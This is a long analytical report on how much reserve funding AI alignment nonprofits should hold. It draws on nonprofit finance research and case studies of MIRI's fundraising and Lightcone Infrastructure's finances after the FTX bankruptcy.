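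The paper interprets this as evidence of agency problems. It considers whether well-funded charities hire better managers and rejects the idea because those charities were less efficient. But it measures efficiency by the share of spending that goes to programmes, and hiring a competent finance director lowers that share too. The data can't show whether a large reserve causes higher pay or whether boards that are generous with salaries are also willing to let reserves build up.

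Later work only partly agrees. Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of “Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms”*, confirmed that excess endowments were unrelated to growth in programme spending. They also found that persistent excess was associated with growth in fixed assets such as buildings, so at least some of these charities were using the money. Calabrese (2018) found no significant evidence that operating reserves raised managers' pay.

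The results may be compatible, because Core and colleagues found the lower programme share and higher chief executive pay only among organisations that held more money than expected. Below the expected level, holding more made no measurable difference to programme share or pay. These findings therefore give a group little reason to worry about building its reserve from three months to 12, unless similar charities hold much less than 12.

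### What carries over to alignment nonprofits

Few alignment groups would qualify for these samples. The tax files that Core and colleagues used covered every charity with more than $10M in assets but only a random sample of about 4,000 smaller ones. Of FAR.AI, ARC, METR and Redwood, only FAR.AI had net assets above $10M at the end of 2024. The researchers also dropped any organisation without four earlier years of revenue, which would have excluded FAR.AI and METR at that time. Their main measure includes restricted money, which could greatly overstate the runway of a group like FAR.AI.

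Mayer's results suggest that volatile income may threaten older organisations more than new ones. Alignment groups are mostly young, and much of their volatility so far has come from rapid growth, so his estimate probably overstates the danger to a group whose income is still rising. It is of little use for judging the danger to a group that has hired in response to that growth and then loses a funder.

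The usual model also predicts that charities with mostly variable costs need smaller reserves, because they can cut spending quickly in a crisis. It treats wages as variable, and Core and colleagues did find smaller holdings at labour-intensive organisations. The model would therefore predict small reserves for alignment groups. But their salaries are closer to a fixed cost because specialists are hard to replace, so the average charity's practice is a poor guide on this point.

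Conservation nonprofits are a closer comparison, since their staff also think the work can't wait. *A lack of response of the financial behaviors of biodiversity conservation nonprofits* considers the argument that conservation is too urgent for organisations to manage money around future contingencies, and likens it to the habit of putting current services first, which leaves charities short of money they can spend quickly. Financial data can't show whether urgency justifies that habit, because the answer depends on the mission.

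The biggest difference between alignment groups and nonprofits in general is that alignment groups share the same few funders. When a single charity loses a grant, most other funders still have money and time to consider it. When a large funder fails, as FTX did in 2022, all its grantees approach the remaining funders at once, and each has to wait longer or accept less. Diversified income may not help much then. Choi found in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* that diversification lowers volatility under normal conditions, which doesn't show that it protects groups in a crisis. A group with grants from three foundations isn't well diversified if all three depend on technology fortunes.

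Excess reserves also do more harm when nonprofits share funders. Core and colleagues point out that when one nonprofit holds more than it needs, others can have too little. That loss is hard to trace among thousands of unrelated charities, but in a field with few funders, an extra year of reserves at one lab may be money that another lab applied for.

The pandemic is the closest example in this research of a shock that hit many nonprofits at once, but governments responded with emergency money, which they are unlikely to do for alignment groups that lose a donor. The year of expenses that Irvin and Furneaux calculated for the most volatile subsectors is probably a better starting point for these groups than three months. Even a year may be too short if every group is looking for a new funder at the same time.

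## MIRI's fundraising and reserves, 2013 to 2026

At the end of 2021, MIRI had net assets of $29.6M, much more than a year of its expenses. It relied mostly on that money for the next four years, while it gave up most of its alignment research and turned to warning the public and governments about superintelligent AI. When it asked donors for money again in December 2025, its public drive raised a little over half its goal. Two large gifts in early 2026 totalled almost four times what the drive had raised.

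The table gives the main figures for selected years. Net assets for 2013 and 2014 come from Civic Intelligence, Siviq's copy of MIRI's tax data, and those from 2021 onwards come from MIRI's audited accounts. The figures for donations and grants exclude investment returns and earned revenue.

| Year | Spending | Donations and grants | Net assets at year end | Part free of donor restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
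| 2013 | – | – | $1.78M | – |
| 2014 | – | – | $2.19M | – |
| 2015 | – | $0.63M (summer drive only) | – | – |
| 2020 | $7.7M | – | – | – |
| 2021 | – | – | $29.61M | – |
| 2022 | $5.36M | $1.60M | $23.76M | $12.18M |
| 2023 | $7.08M | $1.20M | $19.66M | $10.65M |
| 2024 | $6.48M | $0.60M | $15.24M | $8.99M |
| 2025 | $7.66M | $2.29M | $12.37M | $12.17M |
| 2026 | $8M (median budget) | $12.9M (two gifts early in the year) | – | – |

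### The drives of the 2010s

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and took its present name in 2013. It then paid for its growth partly through public fundraising drives with fixed closing dates. Soares (2015), writing as MIRI's executive director, set five targets for the summer 2015 drive and described what MIRI would do at each. With $250,000 it could add one to three researchers to its team of three, besides two who were about to start. With $500,000 it could grow to ten core researchers within a year, and with $1.5M it could recruit specialists from outside the small community that already knew its work. MIRI planned to keep a 12-month runway at these three levels. It would start to lengthen the runway only at $3M, and $6M would pay for a second research team.

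The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400, and was MIRI's largest up to then. It passed the $500,000 target but fell far short of the next one. Below $3M, extra money went toward expanding the team and keeping 12 months of reserves to cover its costs.

The drive ran for five weeks, and MIRI answered questions about its plans on its blog every Monday and Friday. A closing date gives donors a reason not to delay, and the charity learns by a set day how many people it can hire.

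In many drives, a large donor promises to match other gifts dollar for dollar, up to a cap. Matching makes a small gift worth more only if the large donor would otherwise have kept the money or given it elsewhere. MIRI did not use matching in 2015 because the donors who would normally have provided the match were giving to the drive directly. The $631,957 therefore includes money that MIRI might have counted as matching funds in another year.

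MIRI took part in a $2M matching challenge and had reached its $300,000 cap by 27 December (MIRI 2017). By then it had also passed the last of its three targets, counting the matching money it expected. Donations counted towards the total until 11:59 p.m. on 31 December, but the challenge no longer matched them.

A year later MIRI (2018) set its fundraising targets by a rule of thumb, "make enough each year to pay for the next year". The rule keeps a growing charity's runway steady. Suppose a charity starts the year with $4M, spends it all, and plans to spend $5M the year after. Raising $5M gives it 12 months of runway again, while raising only the $4M it spent gives it less than ten. MIRI applied the rule to its "business-as-usual" budget, most of which went to researchers' salaries.

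### Six years without a drive

MIRI ran no fundraising drives between 2019 and 2025 because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021. In April 2020, the foundation Open Philanthropy, then MIRI's largest institutional funder, committed $7.7M over two years. According to the EA Forum's page on MIRI, the foundation's contributions, including that grant, came to almost $15M by June 2022. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave several million dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency in 2021. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb and an anonymous Ethereum investor as major supporters, so a good deal of the money came from technology and crypto fortunes.

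MIRI's expenses also fell, from a peak of $7.7M in 2020 to $5.4M in 2022, after it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) puts its net assets at the start of 2022 at $29.6M, enough for five and a half years at its 2022 rate of spending.

From 2022 to 2024, MIRI spent $18.9M and raised $3.4M in donations and grants, about 18% of its costs. It covered the rest from its savings and the income they earned.

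From 2023 to 2025 MIRI's investments returned $4.75M, more than the $4.09M it received from donors and funders. In 2022, however, it lost $2.1M on its investments, almost five months of spending at the time. At the end of 2025 it had $2.2M in cash, a little over three months of spending, and $9.3M in what the accounts class as equity securities. If those were all shares, a 20% fall in the market would lose MIRI about $1.9M, just under three months of spending on an $8M budget. MIRI described its investments in 2024 as a mix of stocks and bonds, which would make the risk somewhat smaller. The unnamed nonprofit whose policy keeps seven to 15 months of spending out of the stock market is much more cautious than MIRI.

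At the end of 2022, $11.6M of MIRI's net assets, almost half, carried donor restrictions. The restricted total fell by $2.6M in 2023 and $2.8M in 2024, which seems to reflect one or more large gifts that donors wanted spent gradually. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* shows that $6.25M remained restricted at the end of 2024, of which $6.09M was tied only to a period ending in 2025 and not to any project.

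The method used earlier for FAR.AI and ARC, which counts only unrestricted money less property, gives MIRI 16 months of runway at the end of 2024. Counting all its financial assets, $15.0M, gives almost 28 months. The higher figure is much more accurate for MIRI, since nearly all the restricted money was due to become available within a year. The release of that money also made MIRI's 2025 accounts look healthier than they were, because unrestricted net assets rose by $3.2M while total net assets fell by $2.9M.

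MIRI's tax return for 2024 shows revenue of $1.53M, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, while MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) shows $2.07M. The audited accounts count $558,000 in gains on investments MIRI hadn't sold, which a tax return leaves out of revenue. They also subtract investment fees from revenue, while the return appears to list them as an expense, which narrows the gap by about $28,000. A donor who looked only at the return would see a deficit of $5.0M, but MIRI's net assets fell by $4.4M.

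MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024, its first since 2019, but dropped the idea because, according to MIRI (2024), it still had just over two years of reserves. That was more than it usually had when it ran its earlier fundraisers, partly because of a good year in the markets. It forecast $16M in reserves and $5.6M in spending for 2024, and expected to spend $6.5M to $7M in 2025.

All three forecasts turned out to be optimistic. Audited spending for 2024 was $6.48M, about $0.9M more than projected, and MIRI ended the year with about $1M less than it had expected. In 2025 it spent $7.66M. Its reserves at the end of 2024 would have covered just over 23 months at that rate, so it was probably slightly below its two-year target when it decided it could skip a fundraising drive. The error was small and didn't put MIRI in trouble, but the same error at an organisation with a six-month target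 would have used up a sizeable part of the reserve.

### The December 2025 appeal

In late 2025, MIRI expected to end the year with $10M if it raised nothing more (MIRI 2025). Its budget projections for 2026 had a median of $8M and an upper end above $10M. It set a fundraising goal of $6M, which would bring the total to $16M, enough for two years at the median budget.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which makes grants to AI safety groups, had offered to match, dollar for dollar, the first $1.6M that other donors gave by 31 December. That left $4.4M for other donors to give. MIRI also set a stretch goal of $10M, which would have brought its reserves to $20M, or two years of spending at the $10M budget.

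About two-thirds of the median budget ($5.4M) was for people, and MIRI estimated that new staff would cost $0.6M to $1M. Without new staff, MIRI would spend roughly $7M to $7.4M in 2026, and the $10M would last 16 or 17 months. In 2015, the lower fundraising goals had paid for growth and only the higher ones for a longer runway. MIRI reversed this order in 2025. The $6M goal would restore the reserve and leave "a modest amount of room to grow", while faster hiring would depend on reaching the stretch goal.

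MIRI had received only $514,853 before 25 December, leaving about $1.09M of the match unclaimed with a week to go. Donors gave $582,427 on the last day. Without those gifts, MIRI would also have lost about $380,000 of matching money. The first count in January came to just over $1.6M, barely enough to secure the full match, and the total rose to $1,802,437 after MIRI added late cheques, employers' matching gifts and similar items.

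With the match, the drive brought in $3.4M, or 57% of the goal. MIRI called it the strongest fundraising result in its history. The drive drew about 350 donors, only a third more than the summer drive of 2015, although MIRI had since published a bestselling book and AI risk had become a mainstream subject. The average gift had roughly doubled, to about $5,150. The 155 donors who had given before provided 62% of the money. MIRI thought a fall in cryptocurrency prices late in the year might have held back some of its usual supporters.

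The late rush of donations doesn't show how much the match or the deadline added, because many donors may have intended to give in December anyway, for tax reasons or out of habit.

In January, an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9M to complete the goal. Shortly afterwards, Moskovitz gave $10M. The next table calculates the runway at each step from MIRI's own figures. It starts from the $10M that MIRI expected to have at the end of 2025 and ignores any spending in 2026 before the gifts arrived.

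| Step | Reserves | Months at $8M a year | Months at $10M a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drive | $10.0M | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| After individual donations | $11.8M | 17.7 | 14.2 |
| After the SFF match | $13.4M | 20.1 | 16.1 |
| After the anonymous $2.9M | $16.3M | 24.5 | 19.6 |
| After Moskovitz's $10M | $26.3M | 39.5 | 31.6 |

The anonymous gift was enough to meet the two-year target at the median budget. Moskovitz's gift added 15 months, so the money would last until April 2029 at $8M a year, or until about August 2028 at $10M a year. The final total is 2.6 times what MIRI started with, which MIRI described as "roughly tripled".

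MIRI's audited accounts for 2025, signed by its auditor in July 2026, support the starting point. MIRI ended the year with $11.95M it could use within 12 months. Subtracting the $1.8M from individual donors leaves $10.15M, very close to the forecast, because good investment returns made up for spending about $0.55M more than expected. That balance almost certainly excludes the match, since MIRI recorded only $2.29M in donations and grants for all of 2025, much less than the drive raised with the match included.

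Those are MIRI's most recent accounts. Its list of updates in September 2026 included no new fundraising appeal, and it had little need for one because it had enough money for more than three years at the median budget.

### Why two years, and what donors objected to

MIRI's reserve target has doubled since 2015, from 12 months to at least two years. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI said that reserves of this size let it hire with more confidence, start projects and teams that need a long time to produce results, and choose when to raise money by weighing fundraising against its other work.

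MIRI wrote in the appeal that it couldn't tell applicants whether it would hire one or two more communications staff or "many more", partly because it didn't know how much money it would have. It had about 15 months of reserves at the time, more than most of the alignment groups compared earlier, but still couldn't settle its plans for the year. The book is a fair example of a long project. It was still forthcoming when MIRI wrote its 2024 update, and MIRI says it cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Book sales and royalties were $377,593 in 2025, while MIRI spent $350,309 on advertising alone, nearly all of it classified as outreach, which covers its communications work.

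Until the January gift arrived, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 fundraising. When it went back to the public after avoiding drives for six years, it was "highly uncertain" how much support it would find, since both its strategy and the world had changed since 2019. An organisation that runs a drive every year has a much better idea of who will give and how much, which helps when a large funder leaves.

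None of these reasons explains why the figure should be two years rather than 18 months or three years. MIRI's view of AI timelines doesn't obviously explain it either, although Soares, now its president, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50% (*AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, IBTimes UK, 2026).

Commenters who objected to the appeal were mostly worried about how MIRI spent its money. One asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several recent years, and said that MIRI's practice of keeping research private was a poor basis for raising large sums from the public. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI published no exhaustive list because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, most of which would probably fail, and not because of secrecy. The employee added that donors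 who preferred to buy a specific product should give MIRI less. The commenter answered that plenty of flexible organisations still tell donors which projects worked and what they cost.

Another critic asked why MIRI should get $6M to $10M when the money could help the world's poorest people, farmed animals or other AI safety groups. The critic also doubted that MIRI's leaders understood modern AI systems well enough to advise governments. The employee disputed that and said expert opinion was split.

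The request for budgets bears on reserves because a donor who adds to a two-year reserve is paying for work that may not start until 2027 and that MIRI may not yet have thought of. That donor has to trust MIRI's judgement much more than one who pays for next year's work and can judge it by last year's. The employee accepted that outsiders would struggle to predict future projects from past ones, because MIRI meant to try things it had never done. The employee also said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it led to essentially nothing. Donors can reasonably disagree about whether that candour is reassuring. Audited accounts meet only part of the request, since they divide spending into research, outreach, management and fundraising but don't give the cost of each project.

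### What the money paid for

In 2023, MIRI began moving towards public communication and governance research after concluding that alignment research was going too slowly to prevent a disaster.

| Year | Research | Outreach | Outreach as a share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.58M | $0.19M | 4% |
| 2023 | $5.10M | $0.95M | 13% |
| 2024 | $3.25M | $1.76M | 27% |
| 2025 | $1.76M | $3.80M | 50% |

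The decline in alignment research was even steeper than the research column suggests, because MIRI puts most of its governance work under research.

The reserve made this change much easier because it let MIRI hire the new teams and publish the book before finding out how many of the funders who had backed its alignment research in 2019 would also back communications and policy work. MIRI didn't yet know this in 2024, and it warned that weak support would force it to "drastically change" its plans.

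With a smaller reserve, MIRI would probably have had to fundraise sooner. Suppose it had entered 2022 with 12 months of money, about $5.4M, and had then spent and raised exactly what it did, with no investment returns. It would have ended the year with $1.6M, less than three months of its 2023 spending, just as the new strategy was beginning. If it had started with exactly the next two years of expenses, $12.4M, it would have had about $2.8M left at the end of 2023, or five months of spending. In either case, MIRI would have had to raise money for governance and communications work before it had much of either to show. It might have succeeded. It would certainly have spent less in the meantime, so the calculation somewhat exaggerates the danger. But even the two-year target that MIRI later adopted would not have carried it to December 2025. It lasted that long because it held $17M beyond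 two years of expenses.

A critic of the new strategy would say that this surplus protected MIRI from donors' judgement for too long. People who gave in 2020 and 2021 were giving to an alignment research institute, and some of their money was left to help pay for a book launch in 2025. Unrestricted gifts allow this, and a charity that finds its main programme isn't working ought to be able to stop it. Still, the $17M was idle for years while other groups in the field were short of money, although MIRI may not have been free to spend the time-restricted part any faster.

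The drive suggests how much of MIRI's budget its wider public would cover now. If MIRI had received only the $3.4M from the drive, raised the same amount every December and spent $8M a year, its reserves would have fallen by $4.6M a year and run out in about July 2028. With the two gifts, the reserves would last until mid-2031 on the same assumptions. Moskovitz's $10M accounts for more than two of those three extra years and for 61% of everything MIRI raised between the start of the drive and the announcement of the gifts. The 350 individual donors gave 11%.

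MIRI's good position in 2026 therefore depends largely on one person's decision to give, made after the deadline and after the public had given about half of what MIRI asked for. A charity can't plan for a gift like that. The reserve helped MIRI stay open and active long enough to receive it, but an organisation with the same reserve and no such donor would now be trying to raise $4.6M a year.

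## Lightcone Infrastructure and the collapse of FTX

Unlike MIRI, which paid most of its costs from savings for four years, Lightcone Infrastructure had no comparable reserves when the crypto exchange FTX failed in November 2022. Over the next two years it lost two of its three main funders and paid $1.7M to FTX's bankruptcy estate, and its annual spending fell from $8M to $3M. In December 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month of spending. A year later it again had less than a month of spending left, and it told donors that it expected to close if it raised under $1.4M.

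Lightcone runs LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish, and the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work. It also runs Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley, California, that hosts conferences and training programmes. A core team of seven did all of this in 2024. The campus came with a $20M loan. Lighthaven's revenue covers most of its costs, so Lightcone's runway depends on paying customers as well as donors.

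### How a bankrupt funder gets its money back

FTX was one of the largest crypto exchanges until early November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and it couldn't pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been spending customers' money, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

FTX's Future Fund, which made grants to reduce long-term risks to humanity, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160M by September. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing and warned that many promised grants would probably never be paid. Grantees that had already received their money worried that they might have to give it back.

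When a US company goes bankrupt, its remaining property goes into an estate, which new managers run for the benefit of the people the company owes. They can reclaim a payment from the two years before the filing if the company was insolvent at the time and got nothing of roughly equal value in return, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. State laws often extend the period to four years. A supplier that delivered goods at a fair price has a good defence, but a charity usually has a weaker one, because a donor gets little of commercial value in return for a grant.

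The estate claims a sum of money rather than particular dollars, so a charity that has spent its grant still owes the money. If FTX had given $1M to the hypothetical charity that has $3M in unrestricted cash and spends $250,000 a month, and the estate wanted all of it back, the charity's runway would fall from 12 months to eight. This would be true even if the charity had already spent the FTX grant and the $3M had all come from other donors. The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so a cautious grantee would have kept that $1M out of its plans until November 2024.

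### The grants, the hotel and the lawsuit

Lightcone bought the hotel that became Lighthaven about a week before FTX's bankruptcy filing. Oliver Habryka's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), a fundraising appeal by Lightcone's head, puts the price at $16.5M and the renovation at about $6M. According to the FTX estate's court complaint, Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Jaan Tallinn, lent Lightcone $20M secured by the property. The loan covered the purchase and $3.5M of repairs, so about $2.5M of the renovation must have come from elsewhere. That is ten months of spending at Lightcone's later rate of $3M a year.

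Habryka writes that FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. He therefore didn't plan for the campus to break even, and at first expected donors to cover a shortfall of $1M a year. The interest on the loan is also $1M a year, due each November. Lightcone took on this fixed cost in the same month that it lost FTX, whose encouragement had made it seem safe.

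The FTX estate sued in 2024, naming the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity that had been Lightcone's legal home. By that December, Lightcone had settled for $1.7M, about half of what FTX had granted it, and legal fees came to another 15% of the grants. The grants therefore probably totaled $3.4M to $4M, and the legal fees $500,000 to $600,000. The dispute also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. Lightcone had already done the work the grants were for, so it had to find the money elsewhere.

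Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation (SFC), the parent of the fund SFF, provided the $1.7M and treated it as an advance on future grants. Whenever SFF's advisers recommend a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay half and count the other half towards the advance, until the withheld halves total $1.29M. The advisers have to recommend about $2.6M in total before Lightcone receives full grants again. By December 2025 Lightcone had probably repaid about $900,000, since it expected that one more fully used SFF matching offer, with $325,000 withheld, would nearly complete the repayment.

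The terms were generous to Lightcone, which will repay about three-quarters of the advance, without interest and only out of money it hasn't yet received. But the arrangement halved its income from SFF just as SFF became its only large institutional funder. Open Philanthropy could no longer fund Lightcone because of limits set by Open Philanthropy's main donor, Good Ventures. SFF's rules were another obstacle, since they usually kept about half of its advisers out of decisions on Lightcone, often because the advisers were friends with Lightcone's staff. By Habryka's rough estimate, two-thirds of Lightcone's 2022 funding was gone and another sixth was paying for the settlement, which left one sixth.

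Individual donors filled part of the gap in 2023. Buterin and McCaleb, who had both supported MIRI, gave $1M each. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and Habryka gave about $300,000 of his own money. These four gifts total about $2.4M, or almost ten months of spending at $3M a year. For part of 2024, Lightcone cut salaries by half on average, and Habryka took no salary. He thought Lightcone would lose staff if the cuts continued, because they would be earning about a third of what industry would pay them.

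The fall from $8M to $3M a year was probably larger than the cuts to continuing work, because the $8M must have included some of the one-off $6M renovation. Without the construction, Lightcone's spending averaged about $2.3M a year from 2020 to early 2023.

### Two appeals with less than a month of money

In December 2024 Lightcone had $200,000 in the bank, enough for about 24 days, and asked the public for $3M to cover the next 12 months. Habryka said the first million would keep Lightcone open until May 2025, the second would keep it open until the interest payment in November, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of the year.

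About 600 donors gave a little over $2M in that drive, an average of roughly $3,400. Grants in mid-2025 from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the effective altruism community, made up most of the difference. By the end of the year, donations had almost exactly covered what Lightcone spent beyond its earnings.

| 2025 | Cost | Earned | Paid by donations |
|---|---|---|---|
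| Lighthaven, with that year's $1M of interest | $3.6M | $3.2M | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and other projects, after any earnings | – | – | $1.7M |
| Interest left over from the year before | $1.0M | – | $1.0M |
| Total | – | – | $3.1M |

Lightcone's two appeals give slightly different accounts of that left-over interest. In December 2024, Lightcone said the payment had been due in early November of that year and that its lender had agreed to wait until March 2025. In the main text of its December 2025 appeal, it gave the same date and called it 2024's payment, but in a footnote it wrote that it had deferred a payment from 2023 to 2024. The footnote is probably a mistake, because in it Lightcone also described trying to raise $3M to make both payments. That matches the December 2024 fundraiser, when the next payments were due in March and November 2025. Lightcone also said that the mid-2025 grants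 let it make the deferred payment, so the lender may have waited past March, which a commercial bank might not have done.

Lightcone spent as much as it raised in 2025, so its runway was no longer at the end of the year than at the start. MIRI's old rule of raising enough each year to pay for the next also kept its runway from growing, but MIRI had a reserve, while Lightcone started every winter with nothing. In December 2025 Lightcone needed about $2M for the coming year, because it no longer had a second interest payment to make. It hoped to raise $3M, and the extra $1M would have paid for six more months at the same rate.

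If it raised less than $1.4M, Lightcone expected to shut down and start selling Lighthaven unless it had firm promises of more money. With $1.4M, it would survive by mortgaging a smaller building it owns next door, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income. SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6M of donations. It would have added 25%, but it was still withholding half for the FTX advance.

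In June 2026, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lightcone Infrastructure's page on the donation site Every.org, showed $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2M. If all of those gifts qualified for SFF's match, SFF would have added about $182,000, for a total of $1.64M. That would be enough to keep Lightcone open, but short of the goal by about two months of spending. The total may be higher, since Lightcone also takes bank transfers and gifts through charities in other countries. The appeal was still open six months after it began, so Lightcone had probably not rebuilt a reserve by then.

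A donor who had given $100,000 the year before, about 5% of the previous drive, also decided against giving again, partly because he was lukewarm about Lightcone's newer projects. Lightcone didn't expect a second grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund either, because the fund's leadership was changing.

### Other FTX grantees

Several alignment and effective altruism groups held FTX money when the exchange failed. ARC, the theory group, said in late 2022 that its $1.25M grant from the FTX Foundation morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would return the money. The grant equaled two to three months of ARC's 2023 spending. ARC still had about 11 months of reserves at the end of that year, so it could afford to give up the grant.

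The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, received $6.5M from FTX between May and September 2022. In October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court for permission to demand records about those payments. A grantee in this position has to pay lawyers before it knows whether it will owe anything.

Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers advice service 80,000 Hours, settled for about $26.8M, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Lightcone paid about half of what it had received. The estate may have taken what each could afford, since Effective Ventures was much larger and had other funders while Lightcone had little cash, but two settlements are too few to establish that. The estate may also have thought its case against Lightcone was weaker, or not worth the cost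 of a trial.

Within days of FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from organisations that had lost FTX money, and Nonlinear, a small AI safety nonprofit, offered emergency grants of up to $10,000 to people who needed money immediately. These offers helped grantees whose promised payments had stopped. They were less useful to organisations facing clawbacks, because the amount and date of a settlement are not known in advance and many donors would rather not have their gift go to a bankruptcy estate. Tallinn's advance to Lightcone was unusual because it paid for a settlement.

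### What a reserve would have changed

The table tests the usual advice on Lightcone's case. It assumes that Lightcone had entered November 2022 with six or 12 months of expenses from donors other than FTX. The first two rows use its average spending without construction ($2.3M a year), and the other two use its peak of $8M. The table puts FTX's grants at $4M, the upper end of the range, which makes legal fees $0.6M. The third column subtracts the actual settlement and the fees, and the last subtracts full repayment and the fees. The months show how long the remaining money would last at $3M a year with no other income.

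| Reserve | Amount | After the $1.7M settlement | After full repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months at $2.3M a year | $1.15M | $1.15M short | $3.45M short |
| 12 months at $2.3M a year | $2.3M | Nothing left | $2.3M short |
| 6 months at $8M a year | $4M | 7 months | $0.6M short |
| 12 months at $8M a year | $8M | 23 months | 14 months |

A reserve of six months' ordinary spending wouldn't have covered the settlement, and a 12-month reserve would have covered it but left nothing to replace Open Philanthropy's funding. Only a year's reserve at the peak budget, or $8M, would have covered both, and that is far more than a young organisation with a building to renovate could easily have saved.

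The table understates the value of reserves in one way. Lightcone didn't have to pay the estate until 2024 and could have used the money until then. With $2.3M in 2023, it might have paid full salaries, made its interest payment on time, and approached new donors earlier and from a stronger position. It would have been short of money again after settling, but it would have had two years to look for replacement funding instead of a few weeks at a time.

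In another way, the table overstates the benefit of a larger reserve, because it holds the settlement fixed at $1.7M. An estate deciding whether to settle has to consider how much it could collect if it won in court, and it could collect more from an organisation with $8M in the bank than from one with $200,000. If Lightcone had held the larger reserve, it might have had to repay everything, as Effective Ventures did. Even then, it would have had 14 months of runway left, which is much better than having no reserve.

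If Lightcone had saved part of its FTX grants, the estate could have claimed those savings back in full, so they would not have extended its runway. The one advantage of saving such money is that a charity can return it quickly and avoid some of the legal fees. A group that takes a large grant from a new and possibly fragile source should therefore probably build its reserve from its other donors. This is hard in practice, because other donors tend to give less to a group that already has a big grant. It also doesn't reduce the risk of two funders failing together.

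In practice, Tallinn served as Lightcone's reserve. His company lent it the money for the hotel and waited for the interest, he and SFC advanced the money for the settlement, and SFF was the only large institution still making regular grants to it. Larkin counted a backup funder as a reason to hold less in reserve, but Lightcone's backup funder was also its lender and main institutional donor. If Tallinn lost interest in Lightcone or lost his money, it would lose its grants and its patient lender at the same time. Tallinn's company also holds security over the building.

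### Why the building is a poor reserve

Lightcone had substantial assets on paper. It had bought and renovated Lighthaven for about $22.5M, and it owned the building next door, worth around $1M, outright. A balance sheet that valued Lighthaven at cost and left out smaller items would have looked like this in December 2024.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven at cost | $22.5M |
| Building next door | $1.0M |
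| Cash | $0.2M |
| Loan | −$20.0M |
| Net assets | $3.7M |

Dividing $3.7M by $250,000 a month gives almost 15 months of runway. The correct method subtracts the buildings and adds back the loan, which leaves $200,000, or less than one month of runway. The figures differ because nearly all of Lightcone's wealth was in property it needed for its work and couldn't sell quickly.

Selling Lighthaven might not have left Lightcone with any money. If it had sold for $22.5M and selling costs had taken 6% (an assumption), Lightcone would have had about $1.15M after repaying the loan, enough for seven months of spending at $2M a year. At the $16.5M Lightcone paid for it, the sale wouldn't have covered the loan. A hotel fitted out with small conversation nooks for conferences may well be worth less to an ordinary hotel company than it cost to renovate. Lightcone would also have lost $3M a year in revenue.

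The smaller building was better collateral, since Lightcone had no loan on it. But Habryka reported that banks found Lightcone an odd borrower and offered it poor rates, and he asked readers of the appeal to arrange a loan. An organisation in this position should set up a line of credit while it still has money, because lenders are least willing when the borrower has 24 days of cash. Credit is only a partial solution, since it has to be repaid from the same uncertain donations.

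Mortgaging Lighthaven so heavily made it harder for the FTX estate to take, though it also meant Lightcone couldn't use the property to pay salaries. When people asked whether the lawsuit endangered the campus, Habryka said it wasn't really at risk because Tallinn's company had first claim on it. Cash would have been much easier for the estate to pursue. Still, no charity should borrow $20M as protection from a bankrupt donor's creditors.

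Lightcone also needs a larger reserve because of the interest. Three months of reserves at $2M a year is $500,000, half of one interest payment. If bookings fell in the months before November, Lightcone could meet the three-month standard in October and still default. A six-month reserve of $1M would just cover one payment and leave nothing for salaries.

A runway calculation also has to account for uncertainty in Lighthaven's revenue. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, booked the campus for five months in 2025 and brought in about $1.2M of its $3.2M revenue. It then decided to move its summer programme to its own space. Lightcone thought other clients would pay more per day in the long run, but it didn't expect to fill all of the gap in 2026. If it replaced only half of the $1.2M, it would need another $600,000 from donors, a 30% increase on the $2M it was asking for.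 Relying on one customer for over a third of revenue is as risky as relying on one funder for over a third of grants, and a careful runway estimate would count only signed bookings.

### Were the costs the problem?

Some critics think Lightcone needed to cut costs more than it needed a reserve. A commenter on Habryka's appeal asked why six people should cost $1.4M a year, or $230,000 each, at an organisation struggling to survive. Habryka answered that Lightcone had already halved salaries for six to eight months, and that the $230,000 included office space, food, insurance and payroll taxes. Lightcone's policy is to pay about 70% of what its staff could earn in industry.

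Another critic argued in the discussion of the 2025 appeal that a website like LessWrong could run on a tenth of the money, or even a hundredth. LessWrong costs more than $1M a year, including about $120,000 for servers and about $800,000 for the four or so people who work on the site. A tenth of that budget would roughly cover the servers and leave nothing for staff. Lightcone points to the original LessWrong, which it says kept its servers and moderators but stopped developing the software and declined quickly, partly because it never adapted to mobile phones. That is one case, told by the people who replaced the old site, but moderation has since become more laborious as AI-written submissions have multiplied.

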